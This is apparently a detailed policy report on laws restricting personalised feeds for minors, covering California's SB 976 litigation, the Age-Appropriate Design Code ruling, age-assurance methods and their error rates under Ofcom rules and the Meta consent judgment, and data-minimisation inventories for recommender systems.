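Meta compares itself to a newspaper editor who picks stories for local readers, and argues that a state could not make a bookshop drop its categories and shelve books at random. It also relies on Sorrell v. IMS Health, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs to them. Meta argues that speakers are more persuasive when they know their audience, and that a state may not restrict speech because it is persuasive.

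The bookshop comparison is weak because SB 976 restricts sorting posts by information about the viewer but lets a platform sort them by topic, quality or popularity. A closer comparison would be a shop that watches each customer and rearranges the shelves before that customer's next visit.

### The judge's answer: a mirror

Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all three companies an injunction on 5 August 2026. He found that the companies rely on models to predict what will keep each user engaged, rather than deciding themselves what is interesting. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

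Davila agreed with California that a company does not express a message when its algorithm selects what will interest each user. California argued at the hearing that the company decides to show users "blank" because it thinks the content will interest them, and the algorithm fills in the blank. When a company bans nudity, by contrast, its staff fill in the blank themselves. Davila gave the example of a user who sees a series of cat videos because of past viewing, without anyone at the company needing an opinion on cats. People did choose to maximise engagement, but he did not consider that choice a message either.

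The companies argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. Davila disagreed after examining each system. Each company first removes or marks down posts that break its standards, then scores the rest for the individual user. Meta's scores combine predictions, such as how likely the user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, much like the weighted sum that X uses. SB 976 restricts only the personalised part, so a platform can still remove hate speech. Davila accepted the point in Sorrell that information about an audience can make a message more effective, but held that there must first be a message.

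EPIC (2026) welcomed the order and described engagement-maximising features as a "content-agnostic" choice that was profitable for the companies and bad for users. This agrees with Davila's reasoning, since a system that would promote any post holding users' attention expresses no view of the posts.

### Criticism of the order

Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Davila read Moody too narrowly. Davila had reasoned that moderation carries a "moral valence" and personalisation does not. Calvert asks why the Constitution should protect a decision that content is bad but not a decision that content will interest someone. Davila's own order gives this objection some support, because it quotes an earlier Supreme Court ruling on parades that speech need not have a narrow, easily stated message to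 be protected.

Calvert also notes that Kagan's footnote concerned feeds that respond *solely* to users' behaviour. Kagan had observed that the platforms' own standards show up in their main feeds, so those feeds reflect both the standards and users' behaviour. This fits Meta's description of its system, in which demoting clickbait and favouring small creators are part of ranking as well as of the first filter. Davila's division into two stages is therefore too simple. But those choices need no data about the viewer, so Meta could keep them under SB 976.

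A recommender is also not a perfect mirror of its users. The company decides which reactions count by setting their weights, and the feed can end up far from what users say they want, as the Stanford-led study found on X, which is not a party to these cases. This supports the companies' claim that human decisions shape the feed, but it undermines their claim that the message is "you will find this enriching".

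A separate argument is that teenagers have a right to use recommendation tools to find other people's speech. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief making this argument, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The companies had made a similar point. According to TikTok's figures, people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos to the app in 2025 alone, too many for a teenager to browse unaided.

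Davila replied that SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms and that minors can still search. This is a good answer for teenagers who know what to look for, but a weaker one for those who wouldn't think to search for something they would like. However, the Act doesn't stop platforms from recommending popular or hand-picked videos, so teenagers without a personalised feed can still discover videos without searching.

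### Where the appeals stand

The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the feed provisions in the meantime. He refused in August because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The law had been on hold during NetChoice's first appeal, Bloomberg Law reported.

On 10 September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). This was about two weeks after the states announced their settlement with Meta, so the settlement did not end Meta's challenge. California replied on 6 October. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the Attorney General as calling personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and a cause of many harms to children.

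The latest account is Rijo (2026), *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, published on 6 November. The appeal was then still before the Ninth Circuit, and TikTok had to follow the feed provisions in California in the meantime. TikTok had also challenged a second, stricter California law in court.

A win on appeal would directly help only these three companies, because each sued over its own feeds. Another app could cite the decision, but would still have to show how its own system works. Davila also noted that further evidence might show the provisions to be unconstitutional after all, which could change the result for the three.

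### Why the limits on profiling remain blocked

The vagueness objection succeeded against a different law, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, in a case also named NetChoice v. Bonta. A law is unconstitutionally vague if it fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids, or is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech.

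The Act bans profiling a child by default unless the business has appropriate safeguards and meets one of two conditions. Either the profiling is necessary for a feature the child is actively and knowingly using, or the business can show "a compelling reason that profiling is in the best interests of children". Other clauses limit how a business may collect, keep and reuse children's data, with the same best-interests exception. Another clause bans any use of a child's data that the business knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being.

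In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (12 March 2026), Judge Milan Smith explained why the Ninth Circuit kept all of these clauses blocked. California argued that "best interests" has a settled meaning in family law. Smith replied that a family judge studies the circumstances of one child, while the Act requires a company to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. A company has no individual record to work from, and two reasonable companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same recommender.

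The phrase "materially detrimental" had a similar problem. California gave extreme examples, such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Smith was more concerned with sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, because the Act does not indicate whether they count. The clause also refers to "a child", so one child's reaction could put a service with millions of users in breach. The words "reason to know" did not solve the problem, since a company cannot know that it is causing a harm nobody has defined. For the same reason, the judges blocked the Act's ban on dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

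### What remains in force on default settings and location

The Ninth Circuit lifted the trial judge's broader injunction, which had blocked the whole Act. NetChoice had argued that any law covering services "likely to be accessed by children" regulates content. Smith answered that a service can be covered simply because many children use it, so the Act might reach ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps. NetChoice had not gathered evidence about such services, so its facial challenge failed.

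The rest of the Act took effect on 3 April 2026, when the court issued its mandate, the formal order that puts a ruling into effect. *April 3 Update* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, sets out both halves:

| Subject | In force | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default privacy settings | Must offer a high level of privacy, unless the business can show a compelling reason that another setting is in children's best interests | |
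| Profiling | | Ban on profiling by default, with its two exceptions |
| Precise location | No collecting, selling or sharing by default unless strictly necessary for the service requested, and then only for as long as necessary | |
| Signs of tracking | An obvious sign while the service collects precise location, and a signal when a parent or anyone else monitors or tracks the child | |
| Other personal data | | Limits on unnecessary collection and retention, on reuse and on harmful uses |
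| Interface design | | Ban on dark patterns |
| Age | Estimate users' ages or give everyone the children's protections | |

The rules in the middle column came back into force because NetChoice's challenge to the whole Act failed. The judges did not decide whether the default-settings rule or the location rule would survive a challenge of its own. The trial court must reconsider whether the legislature would have passed the Act without a clause, blocked since 2023, that gave companies 90 days to fix a violation. If not, the remaining rules could be struck down too. Until then, companies have no guaranteed grace period, and penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

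Smith's opinion does not settle whether the default-settings rule applies to a switch for personalised recommendations. The rule covers the privacy settings that a service provides to children, so California could argue that such a switch is a privacy setting and must be off by default. The company could reply that the state was using the general rule to enforce the profiling ban that the court had blocked. California's reading would also reward the less protective design, because an app without a switch would have nothing to configure.

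A company that uses the exception to make a default setting less private also takes a risk, because the exception has the same wording that the court found too vague in the rule on profiling.

The location rule in force covers only precise data. A feed that uses only the user's town does not breach it, but can still fall under SB 976.

More specific wording has fared better. YouTube argued that SB 976's term "verified parent" was too vague, but Davila rejected this because "verify" has an ordinary dictionary meaning. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, advises legislators to define phrases such as "best interests of children" or leave them out, and notes that Vermont, South Carolina and Nebraska have already tightened their wording. Johnson filed a brief supporting the Act for the charity Common Sense Media, but the advice follows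 closely from the court's decision.

### Whether a more editorial feed has more protection

Under Davila's reasoning, a feed that expresses more editorial judgement has a stronger claim to be speech. Suppose staff at the video app used by the 15-year-old in San José pick a weekly theme, favour original work over reposts and demote clickbait, and every teenager sees the same ranking. That ranking expresses the staff's judgement, so the company would have a strong speech defence if a state required it to favour other videos. It does not need that defence against SB 976, because the feed uses no information about the viewer.

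If the app then reorders those videos by each teenager's watch history, SB 976 applies, since the order depends partly on user data. The staff's choices would not protect the reordering. Davila expressly declined to treat a whole feed as expression just because it includes some moderation. The company could keep the theme and the clickbait rule, but would have to stop using watch history or get a parent's consent.

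The Ninth Circuit could take a different view, because its 2025 ruling leaves room for a feed in which staff decisions count for more than predictions. A company making this argument would need evidence from its own system, such as who decided to promote a type of video, why, and how much the decision changed what users saw. An instruction to maximise engagement would not be enough on Davila's reasoning.

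Building the recommender's stages separately makes sense whatever the appeal court decides. If the safety filters, quality rules and limits on repeated creators run without personal data, the service can switch off profiled ranking for a minor and leave everything else in place. Meta complained that SB 976 would hinder its efforts to keep upsetting posts away from teenagers. Davila thought the exemption for signals that a user is a minor appeared to cover age-appropriate filtering. A teenager's own request to limit sensitive content is harder to classify, because the exemption for express requests refers to particular items and creators, and "sensitive content" is a category the platform defines.

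## Deciding which users get the protective defaults

To switch off profiled ranking for minors, a service must either know which users are minors or switch it off for everyone. The Children's Code allows a service either to establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risks or to give every user the protections meant for children. The first approach relies on age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age or age band. These methods make mistakes and need additional personal data.

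### Protecting everyone or only minors

Suppose a service has 9 million adults and 1 million teenagers, and 30% of users turn on a personalised feed when it is off by default. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that age checks never fail.

| Design | Users who go through an age check | Adults with a personalised feed | Teenagers with a personalised feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone, protect only minors | 10 million | 9 million | 300,000 |
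| Protect everyone, no check | None | 2.7 million | 300,000 |
| Protect everyone, check age at the switch | 3 million | 2.7 million | None without a parent's consent |

Checking every user's age keeps personalisation for adults, but the service has to collect evidence of age from all 10 million people. Giving everyone the protective defaults avoids collecting this evidence, but 6.3 million adults lose the personalised feed, many of them only because they never open the settings.

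Those adults may then use the service less, which would reduce advertising revenue. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), so a 1% fall would cost it about $594 million a quarter. Age checks are cheaper. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, describes their direct costs as "not prohibitively high" in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Ofcom also found that many pornography sites lost traffic and revenue after introducing checks, but a social media user with friends and years of posts on an app is probably less likely to leave.

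The second design, universal defaults, works only where minors may turn the feed on without a parent's consent, as under the Children's Code. California's SB 976 requires that consent, so the service has to establish a user's age when they try to turn the feed on, as in the third design. Services with universal defaults still have duties about harmful content, and Ofcom recommends strong age checks for some services whose recommenders could show it to children.

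The UK will soon require some services to check age at sign-up. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on certain social media services for under-16s, which it expects to start in spring 2027. But a check that someone is at least 16 doesn't separate a 17-year-old from a 30-year-old, and the Children's Code protects users until they turn 18. Services would need a second check that users are at least 18, or could give protective defaults to everyone who passes the first.

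### Methods of age assurance

Ofcom judges age-assurance methods by their technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. It lists seven that can be "highly effective" at showing that someone is at least 18, including those named in Biometric Update's account of the guidance. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) covers the threshold of 16, for which Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* lists four methods.

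| Method | How it works | Personal data it needs | On Ofcom's list at 18 | On Ofcom's list at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types in a date of birth | Date of birth | No | No |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from a selfie or short video | Image of the face | Yes | Yes |
| Photo ID matching | Software compares an identity document with a selfie | Document details and image of the face | Yes | Yes |
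| Banking check | The user's bank confirms the age threshold | Link to a bank account | Yes | Yes |
| Digital ID | An identity app confirms the threshold | Sometimes only a yes or no, though the app's provider holds more | Yes | Yes |
| Credit card | The service checks that the user has a valid card | Card details | Yes | No |
| Email-based estimation | A company looks up where else the user has used the address | Email address and its history | Yes | No |
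| Mobile operator check | The operator reports whether the number has a child filter | Phone number | Yes | No |
| Age inference | A model predicts age from activity on the service | Behavioural signals and account details | No | No |
| Device or app store signal | The operating system or store passes on an age or age band | Age information that the device or store company already holds | No | No |

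Fewer age-check methods work at 16 than at 18. UK lenders issue credit cards only to adults, for example, so a card can prove that someone is 18, but a 16-year-old doesn't have one. Telecompaper reports that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will probably have to take action to get online. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many adults will also have to verify their age under the four methods.

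Two additions make facial estimation harder to fool. Liveness detection checks that a real person is in front of the camera, not a photograph or recording of an adult. A challenge age sends borderline users to a second check. If the legal threshold is 18 and the challenge age is 21, anyone who looks younger than 21 has to show other evidence of their age. Ofcom found that four of the five social media services it analysed used facial estimation without a challenge age.

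### Inferring age from behaviour

Age inference begins with the age a user declares at sign-up. The service then feeds activity and account details into a model, which keeps updating its estimate. If the estimate is uncertain, or a user tries to open restricted content, the service may ask for a selfie, an identity document or other proof. Four of the social media services Ofcom analysed use inference first, all with models they built themselves. They argue that this approach makes the whole service age-appropriate and is better for privacy, since most users never have to submit proof of age.

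However, inferring age from behaviour is itself profiling, because the service has to evaluate everyone's behaviour to decide who should have profiling switched off. The Children's Code bars services from reusing age-check data, so a service that estimates age from watch time shouldn't use the same model to improve the feed's predictions about the child. The ICO accepts inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust age check, if the service can show that it is necessary, proportionate and effective. Where a service bans under-13s, the ICO does not accept inference as a substitute for a proper check.

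Ofcom's main doubt is whether age inference works. The model needs time to observe a user, and a child who claims to be 18 may see harmful content before the model detects this. Ofcom therefore says a service must protect everyone it has not yet determined to be an adult, including people who say they are adults.

To test the models, Ofcom asked four services how many users had child protections applied to their accounts and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they may have missed a significant proportion of children. The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. Two of the services said they already restrict sensitive content for logged-out visitors. The results are a reason to investigate,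 but they do not measure the models' error rates.

In *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), Ofcom told companies that rely on age inference to switch to a listed method or prove that theirs is highly effective. It also ruled out current inference methods for the under-16 ban, because a new user has no behaviour to analyse at the point of entry.

Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), opened on 16 July 2026, examines whether TikTok keeps harmful content from children and whether its age checks meet the legal standard. The Act doesn't require highly effective age checks from a provider that bans the most harmful categories of content for all users, but the provider must still use proportionate systems to keep that content from children. TikTok told reporters it was "confident" that it complied (Koopman, 2026,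 *Tiktok 'confident' ahead of Ofcom child safety probe*). Ofcom had reached no conclusion when it opened the case. If it finds a breach, it can fine TikTok up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### The Meta judgment's limits on error

The consent judgment between Meta and the states sets numerical limits on these errors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day. By August 2027, Meta must apply at least one age assurance method to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states. The company may license a commercial method or build its own.

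The limits cover teenagers whom Meta wrongly classifies as adults. The last column applies them to a million users aged 13 to 15 and a million aged 16 or 17.

| Method and deadline | Limit, ages 13 to 15 | Limit, ages 16 and 17 | Teenagers misclassified, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, after one year | 3% | 10% | 130,000 |
| Meta's own, after one year | 7% | 14% | 210,000 |
| Meta's own, after two years | 5% | 10% | 150,000 |

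The actual number could be higher, because the limits exclude circumvention, such as a 14-year-old using an older sibling's face. Minors might also pass by trying repeatedly. The judgment allows three completed attempts per method in 24 hours, four in a month and six in two years. If a 17-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, three attempts would give a 27% chance of passing at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because the same face tends to get similar estimates.

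Under the judgment, Meta is presumed to comply with the accuracy rules if it uses a commercial method that has current certification and uses it as the vendor specifies. This presumption doesn't apply to Meta's own methods. An accredited outside tester must test both kinds every year.

A teenager misclassified as an adult misses the judgment's time limits and other protections. The feed can be personalised by default for teenagers as well as adults, so the mistake doesn't change that setting. Under the Children's Code, the same mistake would leave profiling on.

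### The 14-day rule

Meta can't check every new user instantly, so the judgment sets rules for accounts Meta has not yet assessed. For the first 14 days, if a user claims to be an adult, Meta must limit contact from suspected adult predators and model the user's recommendations on teenagers' content settings. After 14 days, Meta must treat any account it still has not assessed as a teenager's, whatever age the user gave.

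Without the rule, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 30 could ignore the check and keep an adult account. However, an exception in the clause gives users who claim to be adults the protections in an earlier provision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) reads the rule as putting these users in full teenage accounts. PPC Land's summary mentions only the two protections from the first fortnight, which would be a much weaker penalty for ignoring the check. The rule also covers only new accounts, though EFF thinks Meta will probably treat existing users who refuse a check in the same way.

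On EFF's reading, an adult who refuses would face limits that only a supervising parent can relax. Under the judgment, people can appeal if Meta wrongly identifies them as minors, but there is no limit on how many adults Meta may misclassify.

### Why fewer missed teenagers means more misclassified adults

Facial estimation produces an estimated age, and the service picks a cut-off above which it treats users as adults. Raising the cut-off catches more teenagers who look older than they are, but also more adults who look young.

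The table assumes that estimates are right on average and vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so about two-thirds fall within 2.5 years of the true age. Each band has equal numbers of users at each age, and every user's true age is a whole number of years. These assumptions are for illustration and do not describe a real product.

| Cut-off | Ages 13 to 15 treated as adults | Ages 16 and 17 treated as adults | 20-year-olds treated as teenagers | 25-year-olds treated as teenagers |
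|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.4% | 27.8% | 21.2% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 22 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 78.8% | 11.5% |

A cut-off of 18 violates both of the judgment's limits for commercial methods. A cut-off of 20 meets them, but half of all 20-year-olds are put in teenage accounts or face another check. More accurate software reduces both kinds of error. If its age estimates had a standard deviation of 1.5 years, a cut-off of 19 would meet the limits and affect about a quarter of 20-year-olds.

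The missing limit on that error matters less because Meta has its own reasons to avoid putting adults in restricted accounts. But the easiest way to get adults out of those accounts is to ask them for more evidence of their age, so a stricter limit for teenagers can mean that more young adults have to upload identity documents.

ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* describes New York's rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, which take effect on 25 January 2027. They set error limits for five age bands, from 0.1% for children aged 7 and under to 15% at age 17, and require services to detect 98% of circumvention attempts. The 15% limit can't be compared directly with Meta's 10% because the two sets of rules exclude different hard cases. New York's main measure excludes refusals and inconclusive results, though a second measure counts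 the inconclusive ones.

### Whether age checks defeat data minimisation

EFF argues that the settlement makes Meta collect, analyse and keep more information about its users, when the states should have pressed it to collect less. Every adult is assessed and, according to EFF, gets no new privacy protection in return. Schmon (2026), writing for EFF in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, similarly warns that the European proposal would undermine the privacy of all users.

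Whether a rule increases data collection overall depends on how much existing collection it stops. The Meta judgment does poorly on this measure because teenagers start with the personalised feed on, so Meta can keep recording their behaviour and add age data to it. Meta must also monitor accounts it has classified as adult and recheck users whose behaviour suggests they are teenagers. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) likewise says that more is needed to address the underlying data practices. The Children's Code does better, since a single face scan can stop a service from building up years of viewing history about a child. Adults who have their age checked still give up data without that benefit, unless the service protects them too.

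The judgment allows Meta to keep data it collects solely for age assurance only as long as it needs to determine the user's age status. Meta must then queue the data for deletion and delete it within a reasonable time. EFF objects that the judgment does not define "reasonable". Meta may also keep technical records to detect circumvention, but must delete them within 90 days once it no longer needs them. It may keep some data about under-13s to train and test a model that detects them, but may not use that data for advertising or to optimise its algorithms. The deletion rule does not cover the user's stated age or the result of the age check.

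The word "solely" leaves a larger gap. If Meta infers age from watch time it already collects for the feed, it didn't collect that data solely for age assurance, so the deletion rule appears not to apply.

Deleting data later also doesn't protect it from a breach while it is stored. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside vendor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The vendor had used the photos to review age appeals, and adults misclassified as minors on Facebook and Instagram may have to go through the same kind of process.

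If Apple or Google establishes a user's age once, every app can rely on the answer without collecting a face scan or document itself. The judgment requires Meta to use reliable signals from their operating systems and app stores, and Ofcom wants device and app store companies to do more. In June 2025, Google's privacy policy director warned that app store checks would give millions of developers detailed age data and miss desktop computers and pre-installed apps. Sending only an age band, and only to apps that need one, would address much of the privacy concern but not the gaps in coverage. The signal is also only as accurate as the evidence behind it. If a parent entered the wrong birth date when setting up the phone, every app would receive the same error.

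**Protective defaults for all.** EFF argues that time limits and a non-personalised feed would be useful to people of any age if they controlled the settings. *Privacy is For the Children (Too)* (Hancock, 2025), also from EFF, favours general privacy protections over age gates. Offering everyone these settings is weaker than turning the protections on for everyone by default. Where the law lets minors turn personalisation on, universal protective defaults cover children without collecting any evidence of age.

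Where the law requires a parent's consent, checking age only when a user tries to switch to the profiled feed reduces the number of people who must prove their age. In the example at the start of the section, 3 million people would face a check instead of 10 million. The video app could first ask the phone for an "18 or over" signal, then offer facial estimation with a challenge age, and request a document only if both fail. It would need to store only the result. An adult who declined the check would keep the non-profiled feed, without the time limits that the Meta judgment imposes on teenagers.

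## Deciding which uses of personal data stay on by default

Once a service knows which users get the protective defaults, it has to decide which uses of their data those defaults switch off. One piece of data often serves several purposes. An app that records how far a teenager got through a video can use that figure to resume playback, which is all the teenager asked for, but also to recommend other videos, choose advertisements and train the model that ranks everyone's feed.

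The service therefore needs an inventory of every use of each data item. Such an inventory is hard to avoid under the Children's Code, because the data minimisation standard lets a company collect and keep only the data it needs for the parts of its service "in which a child is actively and knowingly engaged". The ICO expects the company to separate those parts, then work out what data each one needs and for how long.

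### Making the inventory

Each line of the inventory lists a data item, one purpose for it, and whether the part of the service the user asked for can run without it. The line also shows whether, with the setting off, the service collects the item, stores it, uses it in ranking and uses it to train models. The table gives part of an illustrative inventory for the video app from earlier sections, with profiling off.

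| Data item and purpose | Can the requested part run without it? | Collect | Store | Use in ranking | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped video, to play it | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Playback position, to resume a video | No, if the child uses "resume" | Yes | Until the child finishes the video | No | No |
| Followed accounts, to fill the feed | No | Yes | Until the child unfollows | Yes | No |
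| Search words, to return results | No | Yes | No | For that search only | No |
| Watch time, to recommend videos | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Watch time, to choose advertisements | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Watch time, to train the shared model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Guessed interests, to recommend videos | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Watch time appears on three lines, and the playback position contains nearly the same information. If the phone sends the position to the company's servers so that the teenager can resume on a laptop, the company can work out the watch time from it. A "no" in the collection column then means that the company does not turn the position into a viewing record, and that the recommender and the advertising system cannot read it. Keeping the position on the phone would avoid this, but the teenager could not resume on another device.

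This separation is difficult in practice. Several respondents to the ICO's (2025) call for evidence on children's data said that recommender systems and targeted advertising commonly rely on the same datasets. Some also worried that information children share for school shapes their recommendations. An inventory should therefore record where each item came from and list the service's guesses about a child alongside the data the child supplied.

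Under the Children's Code, a service must not use cookies, the small files that let it recognise a device, for an optional profiling feature until the child turns the feature on. It then needs no separate consent for the cookies, because the child has asked for the feature, but it still needs a legal basis for the profiling.

### What a switch has to stop

Suppose a 15-year-old in London has used a personalised feed for two years and now turns it off. What changes depends on which of the four points the switch controls:

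- If the switch stops only collection, the app records nothing new but goes on ranking videos with two years of stored history.
- If it stops only storage, the app can still react to what the teenager does in the current session, and can pass those reactions to the training system before discarding them.
- If it stops only ranking, the viewing record keeps growing. Advertising and training can still use the record, and the old feed returns, fully up to date, if the teenager ever turns the switch back on.
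- If it stops only training, the teenager's own feed stays as personalised as before.

Ranking and training often run as separate systems, so an engineer can easily turn off the use of personal data in one and leave it on in the other. *ECHO* (2026) describes the recommender of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Its ranking software reads a user's stored history when it builds a feed, while a real-time training pipeline maintains the component that selects from that history. Disconnecting only the ranking software would leave the pipeline running. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on data minimisation in machine learning and also identifies several points in the data pipeline where a developer can minimise data.

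The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, put its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) out for consultation in September 2025. According to a summary of the guidelines, *GDPR and DSA* (2025), while a user has the non-profiled feed on, the platform should not keep collecting data to profile that user for later recommendations.

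DOT Europe (2025), an association of internet companies, disputes this, arguing that the DSA requires very large platforms only to offer a non-profiled option and does not forbid lawful profiling of people who choose it. Meta accused the EDPB of "theoretical privacy maximalism" that would damage safety and user experience. DOT Europe has a fair point about the wording of Article 38, which concerns the feed and does not mention data collection. But the GDPR also applies, and a company would have to explain why it needs a viewing history for recommendations the user has declined. In November 2025, Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* reported that the final guidelines were still awaited.

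The UK Children's Code ties data collection to the part of the service a child is using, so when a child turns off recommendations, the service no longer has a reason to collect data for that feature or keep the old history. The service could wait a few days in case a teenager turned recommendations off by accident, then delete the history.

DOT Europe also objects, more convincingly, to the EDPB's advice against keeping a history of each user's feed-setting choices, because companies need such records to prove consent. A company can reasonably keep the date and content of a consent as a separate entry in the inventory, without giving the recommender access to it.

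### Whether personalisation is the service itself

Some platforms object to the premise of the inventory, arguing that personalised recommendation is the service, so a user who opens the app has already asked for it. The argument is most persuasive for short-video apps, because people often open them without a particular video in mind and would face billions of uploads without a ranking. On this view, turning off profiling in a video app is like turning off location in a map app. DOT Europe adds that treating personalisation as the exception would harm service quality, competitiveness and innovation, and ignore how people already use these services.

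Most video apps cannot use the comparison with map services to pass the ICO's "completely intrinsic" test, because they can still offer a residual service without a viewing history. The very large platforms already have to run a non-profiled feed in the EU, so they would struggle to argue that one is impossible in the UK. That feed may still be worse, but finding out would take experiments on live services.

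The argument can succeed where the child has asked for the profiling itself. An app whose only function is to suggest songs similar to those the user has played cannot work without a listening history. The deciding factor is what the child set out to do, because otherwise a company could make profiling compulsory in any service by describing it as "a personalised feed".

The ICO's call for evidence did little to settle which uses of personal data should stay on by default. Eleven of the 20 responses dealt with recommender systems. Some respondents argued that designers prioritise time spent on the platform to earn more from advertising, and several cited senior executives' public statements linking the two. Respondents suggested remedies such as letting users reset their feeds and not using behavioural profiles of children at all, but none gave an example of existing good practice.

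One respondent's point could support the platforms' case: a generic feed may prevent children with protected characteristics, such as those from ethnic minorities, from finding material that reflects their interests, which some people may see as discriminatory. The same respondent also recognised the danger that a personalised feed reduces children to those characteristics. The ICO acknowledged the concerns about these children, and concluded that the responses supported its own worries about the volume of data, the lack of transparency and the drive for engagement. However, the evidence is thin, because some respondents complained that platforms do not explain their recommender systems, and much of what they said about the use of data therefore came from outside the companies.

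The ICO has tried to get the missing information from TikTok through the notice that the company appealed against. It issued the notice as part of an investigation, opened in early 2025, into recommendations for 13- to 17-year-olds. The ICO explained in December 2025 that TikTok did not have to provide any information while the appeal was pending. That month the ICO also asked Meta about Instagram's recommender systems, according to its *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026). TikTok responded publicly to the investigation by saying that its recommenders operate under "strict and comprehensive measures" to protect minors, The Express Tribune reported.

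TikTok based its appeal over recommender data on the "special purposes" in UK data protection law, which cover journalism, art, literature and academic work. It had already used this argument against a fine the ICO imposed in 2023. According to Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok*, TikTok argued that its processing is artistic because it processes data to provide a service on which users express themselves artistically. A first tribunal rejected this in 2025, and the Upper Tribunal's *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026) upheld that decision. The ruling concerns the fine, but TikTok now has to make the same argument against an unfavourable precedent in the separate recommender appeal.

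### The argument over contractual necessity

The same dispute arises more formally under the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. One basis is consent, and another is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the user. If personalisation is the service, a company could rely on the contract without asking for consent.

When the GDPR began to apply in 2018, Facebook required users to accept new terms or stop using the service, according to Bird & Bird's *Meta*. The terms defined the service as including personalised content and advertisements. A complainant argued that Facebook was forcing users to consent. Facebook replied that it did not rely on consent, because it needed the data to perform the contract.

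Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, accepted the contract argument in a draft decision, according to EIP's *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) publishes its decision*. Regulators in other countries objected, and the EDPB overruled the draft in December 2022. The EDPB found that behavioural advertising was "not a core element of the services", according to its *Facebook and Instagram decisions*.

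A platform could accept that decision and still argue that choosing posts is closer to the core of its service than choosing advertisements, because people open Facebook to read posts. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (CJEU, 2023), a case about Germany's competition authority decided on 4 July 2023. A company can rely on the contract only if the data use is "objectively indispensable", meaning that the main purpose of the contract would fail without it (SCL, *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find*). The Court doubted that personalised content meets this test because, although useful to the user, it "does not appear to be necessary" (quoted in Clifford Chance, *ECJ in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay between EU competition law and data*, 2023).

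National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary for the performance or conclusion* argues that the Court gave an opinion on facts the German court was supposed to establish, and that if personalising a social network is not indispensable, it is hard to see what would be. The second criticism can be answered, since a social network cannot work without storing users' accounts, delivering their messages and knowing whom they follow. The first is stronger. The judgment leaves the final decision to national courts, and a court could reach a different result for a service built entirely around recommendations.

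The UK had left the EU by the time of the judgment, so its courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it. The Children's Code makes the issue less important there. The ICO notes that a company can use privacy settings to give children a choice even when its legal basis is not consent. For example, a company relying on its legitimate interests still has to leave optional profiling off until the child turns it on.

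### How much history a recommender needs

Even when recommendations are on, data minimisation limits a service to keeping only the personal data the recommendations need. Researchers have tried to quantify how much that is.

Biega, Potash and colleagues introduced the method in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020). They treated data as necessary if recommendations became noticeably worse without it. A service chooses the largest loss of quality it will accept, then finds the smallest history per user that keeps the loss within that limit. The limit can apply to the average loss across all users or to each user's loss.

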